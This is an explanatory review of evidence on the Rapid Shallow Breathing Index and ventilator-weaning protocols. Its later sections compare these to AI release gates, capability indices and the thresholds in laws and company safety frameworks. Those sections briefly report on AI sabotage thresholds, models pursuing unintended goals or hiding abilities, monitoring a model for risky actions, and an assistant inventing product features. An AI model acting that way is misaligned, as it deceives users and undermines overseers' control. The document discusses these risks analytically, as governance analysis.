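The difference in weaning time has a p-value of 0.04. If the gate had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25, so the evidence is moderate. The staff also knew which group each patient was in, and their decisions affected how long weaning took.

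The full-day gap between the medians may overstate the delay for most patients. Staff screened once a day, so weaning times probably clustered around whole days, and the median could then shift by a day even if the gate delayed only a few people. For example, if 52% of patients without the gate and 47% of patients with it were off the ventilator by day two, the median would be two days without the gate and three days with it.

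The reassuring result on safety is less certain than the result on time. Boles and colleagues found that one in eight patients who had passed an SBT failed extubation. At that rate, a trial with about 150 patients in each group could not have ruled out a difference of about seven percentage points in either direction. A gate that prevented one failed extubation for every 25 patients, or four percentage points, might be worth some delay, but a trial of this size would probably not have detected that benefit.

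### Why an extra gate costs time

Many of the patients the gate turns away would have failed the SBT anyway. The gate spares them an unpleasant hour or two and spares staff the work of watching them, but it adds little safety because the tube is still in place during an SBT. *Mechanical power normalized to lung-thorax compliance indicates weaning readiness in prolonged ventilated patients* reports no evidence so far that a failed SBT does harm if staff resume ventilation at once. The paper cites an experiment in which patients who failed did not develop the kind of diaphragm fatigue that would suggest muscle injury. It also reports that patients who failed up to three SBTs before coming off the ventilator were no more likely to die than those who came off more easily.

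Other patients with a high index would have passed the SBT and done well. The gate only delays these patients, usually by at least a day if staff repeat the check each morning. Some will be held back again the next day. For example, a short woman with a narrow breathing tube may score 108 partly because of her height and the tube, which will be the same the next morning.

The gate can make extubation safer only by stopping patients who would pass the SBT and then fail once the tube is out. Some of these patients have a high index, but many fail because of a weak cough, too much mucus or drowsiness, which the index doesn't measure. Any extra test also holds back some patients who are ready, and the SBT would catch most of the unready patients that the index could find anyway.

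A small Thai study suggests how little the index adds once patients meet the other criteria. Chanpharm and Bhurayanontachai (2014), in *Role of the rapid shallow breathing index*, analysed 120 cases in which staff recorded the index but continued weaning whatever it was. The success rate was 89.2% on clinical criteria alone and 92.2% on clinical criteria plus the index, a difference well within chance. (Their text gives these two figures in the opposite order from their table, but 89.2% is 107 of 120, so the table is probably right.)

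### Tobin's case for an earlier trial

Tobin, who co-invented the index, argues in the editorial *The new irrationalism in weaning* that its sole purpose is to make a doctor consider an SBT sooner than he or she otherwise would. He compares it to the urine dipstick test for diabetes, which doctors use before the slower glucose-tolerance test. The task force that rejected the predictors wanted doctors to use the first few minutes of the SBT as the screen instead. To Tobin, this is like starting the glucose-tolerance test and then doing the dipstick test.

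Tobin would measure the index when the doctor puts the chance of success at about 20% to 40%. The doctor would not normally order an SBT then, so a passing score acts as an alert. Tobin thinks doctors need the alert because people tend to be more confident in their judgements than the evidence justifies. A doctor who feels sure that a patient isn't ready has no reason to check.

Trivedi and colleagues found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 58%, which gives a rough idea of what the alert could do. At those rates, a pass would raise a patient's chance of success from 20% to 33%, or from 40% to 57%. That would be a poor reason to take out the tube, but it would be reasonable to spend an hour or two testing whether the patient can breathe without it.

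Suppose there are 100 such patients, 30 of whom are ready, and their doctors plan to wait. The same error rates give these results:

| Policy | Patients given an SBT | Ready patients given an SBT |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, as the doctors planned | 0 | 0 |
| SBT only after a passing index | 54 | 25 |
| SBT for everyone | 100 | 30 |

Using the index gets 25 ready patients to an SBT who would otherwise have waited. Giving everyone an SBT would also reach the five ready patients the index misses, but it would take 46 more SBTs. Much of the disagreement is about which alternative to the index is more realistic. Tobin assumes the doctor would otherwise wait, and he points out that an SBT is a poor screening test because it takes 30 to 120 minutes of supervision. His opponents assume the hospital can give an SBT to anyone who meets a few basic criteria.

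Tanios and colleagues compared the policies in the bottom two rows, among patients who had already passed the daily check. Without the gate, all of those patients had an SBT. The gate could therefore only reduce the number of SBTs, so the trial could not have shown the benefit that Tobin describes.

A fair test of Tobin's proposal would enrol patients whom doctors expect to fail. In one group, staff would measure the index and start an SBT in those who pass. In a second group, patients would wait until their doctor decides to try. A third group would get an early SBT regardless of the index, to show whether measuring it adds anything to trying early. Tobin's editorial cites no trial of this kind. The calculation above is also uncertain, because the pooled error rates come mostly from patients who were much more likely to succeed.

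Tobin's closest evidence is a trial of a computer system that automatically checked whether patients were ready and cut weaning from 5 days to 3. But Akhtar explains in *Ventilator Weaning* that the system was built into the ventilator and guided weaning through pressure support. The improvement could have come from how the machine managed that support rather than from earlier screening. Tobin's claim that doctors could achieve the same result by measuring the index is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

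An early alert also has risks if the SBT that follows is too easy. A 2026 review by Burns and colleagues describes a trial that combined earlier screening with SBTs at a constant airway pressure of 10 cmH<sub>2</sub>O. The pressure probably made the SBTs easier to pass, and more patients needed the tube again.

### Do fixed rules beat a doctor's judgement?

Tobin and his opponents agree that doctors often wait too long to take patients off the ventilator, and they cite the same two trials from the 1990s as evidence. *The Role of Weaning Parameters in 2008* (Pierson, 2008) explains that these trials were meant for patients whose doctors considered them difficult to wean. Before enrolling anyone, the researchers gave each patient a two-hour SBT to make sure they still needed the ventilator. Nearly three quarters did not, and staff could remove the tube. Pierson concludes that staff should check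 readiness with an SBT instead of trying to predict it, while Tobin concludes that they should have measured the index days earlier.

Burns and colleagues describe similar, more recent evidence from a trial in which a set procedure identified 95 patients (25%) as ready for extubation although their doctors had predicted they would need more than another 24 hours on the ventilator. These studies looked for patients whom doctors had underestimated, so they don't show how often doctors overestimate patients. They do suggest that leaving the timing entirely to a doctor's judgement also produces many false holds.

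A fixed routine can reduce them. In a trial of 300 patients by Ely and colleagues, *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients capable of breathing spontaneously* (1996), a daily check and SBT cut the median time on the ventilator from 6 days to 4.5. Staff screened all patients every day, and those in the intervention group who passed went straight to a two-hour SBT. If they passed that too, an investigator personally told their doctor that they had an 85% chance of staying off the ventilator for 48 hours. The other group was screened daily but otherwise received usual care. But the routine did not get patients out of intensive care or the hospital any sooner, according to Rubenfeld's commentary on the trial, *Weaning physicians from weaning*.

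The daily screen in that trial included an RSBI cut-off of 105, and the routine as a whole worked better than usual care. But the trial didn't test the index separately. The benefit could have come from the automatic SBT or the conversation with the doctor, while the index contributed nothing or even slowed weaning. Tanios and colleagues later varied only the use of the index, and patients came off the ventilator sooner without it. Together, the trials suggest that the routine helped because it got clinicians to try taking patients off the ventilator, and that it might have helped more without the index.

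Tobin objected to the 1996 trial on other grounds. He wrote that 76% of the usual-care patients, but none of the others, had received a type of support in which the machine delivers a set number of breaths and the patient breathes unaided in between. If that method slows weaning, the comparison would make the routine look more effective than it was. Ely (2007) replied in *Comment on "Remembrance of weaning past"* that Tobin had made a factual error.

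The case for screening protocols doesn't depend on who was right. *Frequency of Screening and SBT Technique Trial* (Burns, Rizvi and colleagues, 2019) cites a Cochrane review of 17 randomised trials with 2,434 patients. In the review, screening protocols shortened weaning, time on the ventilator and time in intensive care, although the trials had varied patients and some risk of bias.

Protocols seem to help less where ordinary care is already very good. Morris (2004), in *Clinical trial of a weaning protocol*, discusses a trial by Krishnan and colleagues that found no difference between a protocol and usual care. The unit had ten doctors for 14 beds and used a checklist on its rounds. Tobin took the result as a sign that an intelligent doctor who adapts research to each patient will do better than a rigid protocol. Morris thought this went well beyond the data, because the two groups had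 probably received similar care. Staff had trained in the protocol for two months before the trial, and doctors could use parts of it, including the RSBI, for usual-care patients. Morris's reading is stronger, because a trial that finds no difference gives no reason to think that doctors do better on their own.

### Checking more often

If patients wait because nobody notices they are ready, checking more often should help. A trial led by Karen Burns, published in 2024, tested this by comparing screening once a day with screening at least twice a day. It also compared SBTs with low pressure support to unsupported SBTs on a T-piece.

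All the groups used the RSBI as a gate. Under the protocol that Burns and colleagues published in 2019, patients could start an SBT only if their index was under 105, measured over two minutes of breathing without support. Maged Tanios, whose trial had found that this gate prolonged weaning, co-wrote the protocol.

Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises medical trials, gives the results for 797 patients in 23 North American intensive care units. The median times to successful extubation were:

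| | SBT with pressure support | SBT on a T-piece |
|---|---|---|
| Screening once a day | 2.0 days | 3.1 days |
| Screening at least twice a day | 3.9 days | 2.9 days |

Overall, the frequency of screening made no clear difference. But among patients whose SBTs used pressure support, more frequent screening almost doubled the time to successful extubation. Those screened more often also stayed longer in intensive care, with a median of 6.2 days instead of 5.0.

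This result may not hold up. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that screening frequency and the type of SBT would not affect each other. The doctors who decided when to remove the tube knew which group each patient was in, and the analysis left out 40 of the 837 patients enrolled.

Patients who were screened more often had more SBTs, so a shortage of SBTs does not explain the delay. Critical Care Reviews suggests that frequent testing may have changed how doctors made decisions. Perhaps a doctor who knows another SBT is due that afternoon finds it easier to put off removing the tube. Better screening can't prevent delays that happen after a patient has passed an SBT. *Breathing Easier* (2024), an appraisal from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, cites a study in which only 55% of patients who passed an SBT came off the ventilator before having another one.

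Because every group had the same gate, the trial can't show whether the gate helped. It is somewhat reassuring about the safety of the SBT, since only nine of the 797 patients had an adverse event linked to one. Eleven patients had an adverse event linked to the screening, which included measuring the index. But patients with a high index never reached the SBT, and they might have had more adverse events during it.

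### Current guidance and use

In the 2024 guideline of the American Association for Respiratory Care, Roberts and colleagues suggest that the RSBI is not needed before an SBT. They rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate, and the recommendation is conditional, which leaves room for doctors to decide differently for some patients. *Brazilian recommendations of mechanical ventilation 2013* ranks the index among the most accurate predictors but advises doctors to calculate it only when the decision is difficult, and never to decide whether a patient has an SBT from the index alone.

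Doctors still disagree about the index despite the guidelines. Tobin responded to an earlier American guideline with a letter titled *CHEST-ATS Guidelines on Weaning/Extubation Ignore Scientific Principles* (2017). In October 2024, a few months after the respiratory care guideline came out, the American College of Chest Physicians scheduled a debate at its annual meeting on whether the index helps predict who can come off the ventilator. CHEST Daily News quotes the session's chair, Daniel Ouellette, as saying that most doctors in the field have used the index, but that its use has become "more nuanced" over three decades.

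Many American hospitals still include the index in their protocols. *Comparison of Spontaneous Breathing Trials in Clinical Practice and Current Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a survey published in May 2025, found it in the protocols of 16 of 26 institutions (61.5%). Even if the 26 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 78%. The survey appeared less than a year after the guideline, so hospitals had little time to change their protocols. Some of the 16 may calculate the index during or after a spontaneous breathing trial instead of using it to decide who gets one, so fewer than 16 may use it as a gate.

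Even the index's role as a screen is therefore in dispute. A hospital that already gives an SBT to everyone who passes a basic daily check has little reason to add the index. A hospital where patients wait until a doctor thinks of trying an SBT might benefit from Tobin's alert, but adopting the daily check might work just as well.

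## Do several measures together do better than one?

Several measures can do better than one if they detect different problems, but adding measures can also make a prediction worse. Researchers have had many measures to try since the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) appeared in 1991. In their 2026 review, Burns and colleagues cite a count of 145 predictors of weaning failure across 140 studies, and note that few indices or scores have been tested in a randomised trial.

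### A combined index that did worse

Yang and Tobin introduced two indexes, the RSBI and CROP, in *A prospective study of indexes predicting the outcome of trials of weaning*. CROP combined four measurements: the compliance of the lungs and chest (how easily they stretch), the breathing rate, the oxygen level in the blood, and the maximal inspiratory pressure (how hard the patient can pull in air against a closed airway). It predicted outcomes less accurately than the RSBI, although it seems to cover more of what can go wrong. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the RSBI, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20.

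Including maximal inspiratory pressure may have weakened CROP. Used alone, that measurement had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.61, and its cut-off passed every patient who succeeded but also 89% of those who failed. CROP multiplies compliance, oxygenation and pressure, then divides by the breathing rate, so a measurement that says little about the outcome can still change the result a lot. The RSBI itself combines two measurements, so what each measurement adds matters more than how many there are.

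Letting software choose the weights does not necessarily solve the problem. In *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied 5,202 patients at a Taiwanese hospital who had passed a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT). They fitted simple statistical models to 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The RSBI alone had an area of 0.637, and adding two measures of breathing muscle strength lowered it to 0.616. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it could also be real, because some patterns that software finds in one group of patients are accidents that don't recur in the next.

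### Two rules for combining tests

The simplest ways to combine two tests are to require a pass on both or to accept a pass on either. Suppose each test has the RSBI's pooled sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 58%, and that their errors are independent. Then, among patients who would succeed, those who fail one test are no more likely than the others to fail the second, and the same is true among patients who would fail.

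If staff require both passes:

- sensitivity = 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69, because a ready patient now has to pass twice
- specificity = 1 − (0.42 × 0.42) = 0.82, because an unready patient gets through only if both tests miss the problem

If staff accept either pass:

- sensitivity = 1 − (0.17 × 0.17) = 0.97
- specificity = 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34

The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients, 710 of whom would succeed without the ventilator.

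| | One test | Both passes required | Either pass accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 122 | 51 | 192 |
| False holds | 121 | 221 | 21 |
| All mistakes | 243 | 272 | 213 |

Both rules reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, as moving the cut-off on a single test does. The second test still helps, because the same reduction in one kind of mistake comes with a smaller increase in the other. If RSBI scores followed bell curves of equal width among successes and failures, a cut-off strict enough to give a specificity of 82% would have a sensitivity of about 59%. Two independent tests together would give the same specificity with a sensitivity of 69%.

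Accepting a pass on either of two measures suits a screening test, while requiring both makes more sense just before staff remove the tube. If patients must pass every test, the share of ready patients wrongly held back rises quickly as tests are added. Five independent tests that each wrongly hold back 17% of ready patients would together hold back 61%.

Real tests are seldom independent, and the RSBI and the SBT tend to flag the same patients. The next table shows what happens to the two imaginary tests as their results become more alike. A correlation of 0 means their errors are independent, and 1 means the second test always gives the same result as the first.

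| Correlation within each group | Both required: sensitivity / specificity | Either accepted: sensitivity / specificity | Likelihood ratio for two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% / 82% | 97% / 34% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 76% / 70% | 90% / 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 83% / 58% | 83% / 58% | 2.0 |

If two tests pass exactly the same patients, a second pass adds no information, though a doctor who sees both may still feel reassured. The best test to combine with the RSBI would therefore be one that measures something the RSBI doesn't, such as cough strength, even if it were no more accurate than the RSBI.

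Grillo-Ardila and colleagues recommend using readiness tests in parallel and describe an "OR rule", under which the overall result is positive if any one test is positive. It isn't clear what they mean by "positive". In their accuracy figures, a positive result predicts failure, so the rule would hold back anyone who fails at least one test. But they also write that one negative result among positive ones still supports taking the patient off the ventilator, which makes sense only if a positive result means the patient is ready. With the two imaginary tests, the rule would wrongly hold back 31% of ready patients under the first reading and 3% under the second.

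### Newer bedside tests

Several newer tests look much better than the RSBI. In the overview by Grillo-Ardila and colleagues, three of the strongest were:

- **Lung ultrasound.** The operator scores 12 areas of the lungs for lost air, and a total of 17 or more out of 36 predicts failure.
- **An ultrasound version of the RSBI.** It replaces the volume of each breath with the distance the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, moves.
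- **Brain natriuretic peptide (BNP).** This substance in the blood indicates strain on the heart. A rise of more than about 13% to 20% during an SBT predicts failure.

The overview measures how well each test detects failure, so the table swaps the overview's sensitivity and specificity to match the definitions used here. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Test | Patients (studies) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Quality of evidence |
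|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung ultrasound | 315 (5) | 87% (62–97%) | 94% (59–99%) | Very low |
| Ultrasound RSBI | 568 (9) | 87% (79–92%) | 84% (76–90%) | Low |
| Rise in BNP | 257 (5) | 82% (73–89%) | 88% (83–92%) | Low |

The studies averaged between 51 and 63 patients, about the size of the group in which Yang and Tobin first tested the RSBI. Small early studies tend to make a test look better than it is, as theirs did. Researchers often choose the cut-off that works best in their own patients, and they are more likely to submit striking results to journals. The reviews behind the ultrasound RSBI and BNP figures were also rated high-risk for how they combined their data, as was the 79-study RSBI review.

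It is still uncertain whether lung ultrasound makes fewer mistakes than the RSBI. In the group of 1,000 patients, its central estimates imply about 110 mistakes, fewer than half as many as the RSBI makes. The low ends of both confidence intervals imply about 389, far more than the RSBI makes.

The tests also differ in what they could add. The ultrasound RSBI still uses the breathing rate, so it is more a replacement for the original RSBI than an addition to it. BNP could reveal heart trouble that a one-minute breathing measurement can miss. But staff need an SBT to see whether BNP rises, so it can help them decide whether to remove the tube, not whether to start the SBT.

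### Predictions from machine learning

Machine learning can combine many measurements without a formula fixed in advance. The software uses data from past patients to find which combinations of readings preceded success or failure.

On past records, these models usually beat the RSBI. Bakos, Szabó and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients*, pooled 47 models from 14 studies with 34,322 patients. The conventional machine-learning models averaged an area under the curve of 0.88, and those using deep learning, a more complex method, averaged 0.85. The RSBI had 0.58, but its confidence interval ran from 0.19 (far worse than a coin toss) to 0.89 (as good as the 1991 result).

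Bakos and colleagues do not recommend any of the models for routine use. The six best-performing models all came from datasets of fewer than 250 cases, and a flexible model can easily fit peculiarities of so few patients. Only five of the 26 studies in their wider review tested a model on data from outside the group used to build it. Bakos and colleagues also could not compare the models with doctors' own decisions, the comparison a hospital would care about most.

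A more recent study, Sarı and Aliyeva's *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 48-Hour Extubation Success in Mechanically Ventilated Children* (2026), has the same weakness. It reports an area under the curve of 0.983, with a confidence interval of 0.971 to 0.993, but its data came from 341 children at one hospital, only 43 of whom failed extubation. The narrow interval accounts only for chance variation among similar patients, so the area could fall outside it at a hospital with different practices and equipment.

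The study by Chen and colleagues is much larger. Their best model used 12 items from the medical record and had an area under the curve of 0.861, compared with 0.637 for the RSBI in the same test patients. But all the patients had already passed an SBT, and the RSBI is least useful at that point. It averaged 34 in patients who succeeded and 41 in those who failed.

Even this model would produce many false holds. Only 7.3% of the patients failed extubation, and 77% of those the model predicted would fail succeeded. In the test group of 1,561, following its predictions would have meant holding back roughly 290 patients who did well in order to stop about 87 of the 114 who didn't. The admitting department was one of the model's most influential inputs, ahead of the RSBI. Surgical patients did better at this hospital, but they may not at one that admits different patients to its surgical wards.

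In *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract warning signs from respiratory therapists' notes, and found that these signs improved predictions of failed extubation. Like a cough test, the notes are promising because they may reveal problems that no ventilator setting reflects.

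### Do better predictions change what happens to patients?

There is little evidence yet that several measures together do better than one. Burns and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 540 patients of the Extubation Prediction Score (ExPreS), which combines several measurements. When the researchers left out patients whose care had departed from the plan, fewer patients in the ExPreS group needed a breathing tube again within 48 hours. When they included all patients in their randomly assigned groups, the benefit was no longer clear. The second analysis is more trustworthy because patients whose care goes to plan may differ from the rest.

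Chen and colleagues report that a dashboard based on their models for earlier stages of weaning shortened the time patients spent with a breathing tube by about 21 hours. That would be a large benefit, but unless the comparison was randomised, other changes in care could account for some of it.

Extubation Advisor, a Canadian tool, is further along. It analyses how much a patient's breathing rate varies during an SBT, because too little variation is a warning sign. The study behind it, *Do heart and respiratory rate variability improve prediction of extubation outcomes*, enrolled 721 patients but excluded 287 because of poor data or departures from the protocol. A hospital that made such a tool compulsory would need a plan for patients without a usable reading.

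Regulators in Canada and the European Union have already approved Extubation Advisor, according to the University of Ottawa's *Turning ICU monitoring data into decision support for ventilation care*. Its inventor, Andrew Seely, founded the company that makes it. A trial with 100 patients is complete, but Burns, Allan and Lee explain in *Liberation from mechanical ventilation using Extubation Advisor Decision Support (LEADS)* that its purpose was to find out whether a larger trial was feasible. A 700-patient trial would test whether the tool improves outcomes, but the university describes that trial as a grant application.

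Results from elsewhere in intensive care give some reason for caution. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Eight trials reported improvements in some part of the care process, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse, but only two reported fewer deaths.

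### A software gate with five measures

The same questions arise when a developer combines several measures to decide whether to release an AI system. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate for an AI assistant that answers marketing questions and was still in internal testing. Each new version had to meet five conditions:

- it completes at least 80% of its test tasks
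- it keeps track of the conversation in at least 90% of research tasks with earlier messages
- it answers within 15 seconds in about 95% of cases
- it passes at least 95% of safety tests
- it cites evidence in at least 80% of answers that need it

A version that met all five targets went ahead. The gate rejected a version if any measure fell below 70% of its target, and engineers reviewed versions with smaller shortfalls.

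The gate originally had a sixth measure, for helpfulness. Over 38 test runs, it ranked the versions in the same order as the measure of task success, because both relied on the same checks for errors. Maiorano merged the two. Like the copied test in the earlier table, a separate helpfulness measure would have made the gate look more thorough than it was.

The gate rejected the versions in the first two runs because they cited evidence in only half of the answers that needed it. Both had completed 100% of their tasks and passed 97% of their safety tests. Without the evidence measure, all 38 runs would have passed. Every run scored 100% on keeping track of the conversation, so that measure could not separate good versions from bad ones, although it might catch a future fault.

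This is a good example of a measure that helps because it detects something the others miss, but it doesn't show how often the gate was right. Maiorano counted a version as a severe failure if the full gate rejected it, so by definition the full gate could not miss one. Checking the gate's accuracy would require an independent outcome, such as complaints from users after release.

The closest thing to an independent check is less encouraging. Two people judged 60 individual answers without knowing the automated verdicts, and agreed with those verdicts 67% and 63% of the time. After allowing for chance, the agreement was slight for one person and zero for the other. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the system rejected 16 of the 20 failed answers only for being too slow, which a reader can't see. However, a separate AI judge rejected nine of the 40 answers the system had accepted,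 for faults that a quality gate should catch, such as invented product features.

### One score from 38 benchmarks

A composite capability index takes a different approach and turns many benchmark results into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score follows

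score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

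For example, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, at 0 and its α at 1. They estimated a capability of 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5 from 2025. The formula predicts a score of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks. This is useful because the data cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The combined number can also predict better than a typical benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 85% of the variation between models in the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

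However, a single number can't show what a model is unusually good or bad at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the scores and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

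The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count roughly twice as much without adding information about the models. Maiorano could spot two identical measures among six, but partial overlap among 38 benchmarks is harder to see. The index also has the benchmarks' flaws, including errors in answer keys, a tilt towards mathematics and reasoning, and test conditions unlike everyday use.

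Ho and colleagues designed the index to track progress, and these limitations matter less for that purpose than they do if a developer uses the index to decide whether to deploy a model. A composite lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another, so a model with ordinary overall capability could pass a limit on the index despite being exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. Separate limits for each ability would avoid this, but they would also wrongly hold back more models.

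## Which AI release decisions turn on a single number?

Almost no published rules let a single number decide whether a company may release an advanced AI system. Under laws in the European Union, California and New York, the amount of computing used to train a model determines which developers have extra duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their own thresholds mostly in words, and people at each company judge whether a model has crossed them. These developers' published policies don't base release on one benchmark score, so criticism of that practice doesn't apply to the policies.

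### Training compute in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of word fragments the model trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Its developer can make this estimate before training begins.

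That model would fall just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, then duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
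| SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A public report with each new model of this size, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | The duties above, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

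None of these laws bars a release just because a model crosses a threshold. The European threshold doesn't fully determine who has the extra duties either, because a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers just as capable.

The laws leave much of the release decision to the developer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. How much the law requires of companies therefore depends on what they write in their frameworks.

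### How the three developers decide

The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Other thresholds cover more advanced weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it does not fix the tests in advance. Instead, staff write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models being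 risky too, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

The reports give arguments instead of a score. In its discussion of models that pursue unintended goals, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. A reader could accept seven of the claims and still reject the conclusion.

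OpenAI relies more on preset numbers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds, called High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, adds that models undergo a set of tests before release. OpenAI decides beforehand which results would suggest that a model has reached a threshold.

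But OpenAI treats these tests as approximations that can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, though they cannot prove that it has. The company also considers the quality of the tests and experts' attempts to misuse the model, then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

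Google DeepMind's thresholds are closer to a forecast of harm. In its September 2025 framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Staff run early-warning tests with preset alert levels. If a model has reached a threshold, an internal governance body must accept a written safety argument before release.

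Two models from April 2026 show how loosely release decisions can be tied to thresholds. In tests of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but the company still chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the company's documents, this was a separate judgement about cyber risk that the policy did not require.

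OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026, test results and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions. It left open the possibility of a release and said it was testing whether its safeguards were strong enough for one.

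### A threshold with a number in it

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in two ways, one of which involves a number. The first is if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

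Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing and train models three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In autumn 2026 the evaluation organisation METR examined how fast Anthropic was progressing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR based the estimate partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The estimate is almost no help in applying a cut-off of two, because the true rate seems about as likely to be above it as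 below.

People who looked at the evidence reached different conclusions:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.
- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, concluded from its published findings that progress had already passed the threshold.
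- Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. In a stock market filing the next day, it said it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this with the words "observe or expect". But the company can therefore cross a numerical threshold because of a forecast, without any new measurement.

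A nurse needs only a breathing rate and a volume to work out the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI), but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation behind an AI release decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

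Crossing this threshold can require an outside review of the next risk report, but it does not automatically stop a release. The policy also commits Anthropic to delay development and release as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay from that day, describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation it proposes. The pause therefore looks more like a decision by the company's leaders than the result of a fixed rule.

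### What outside assessments found

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal by copying one another.

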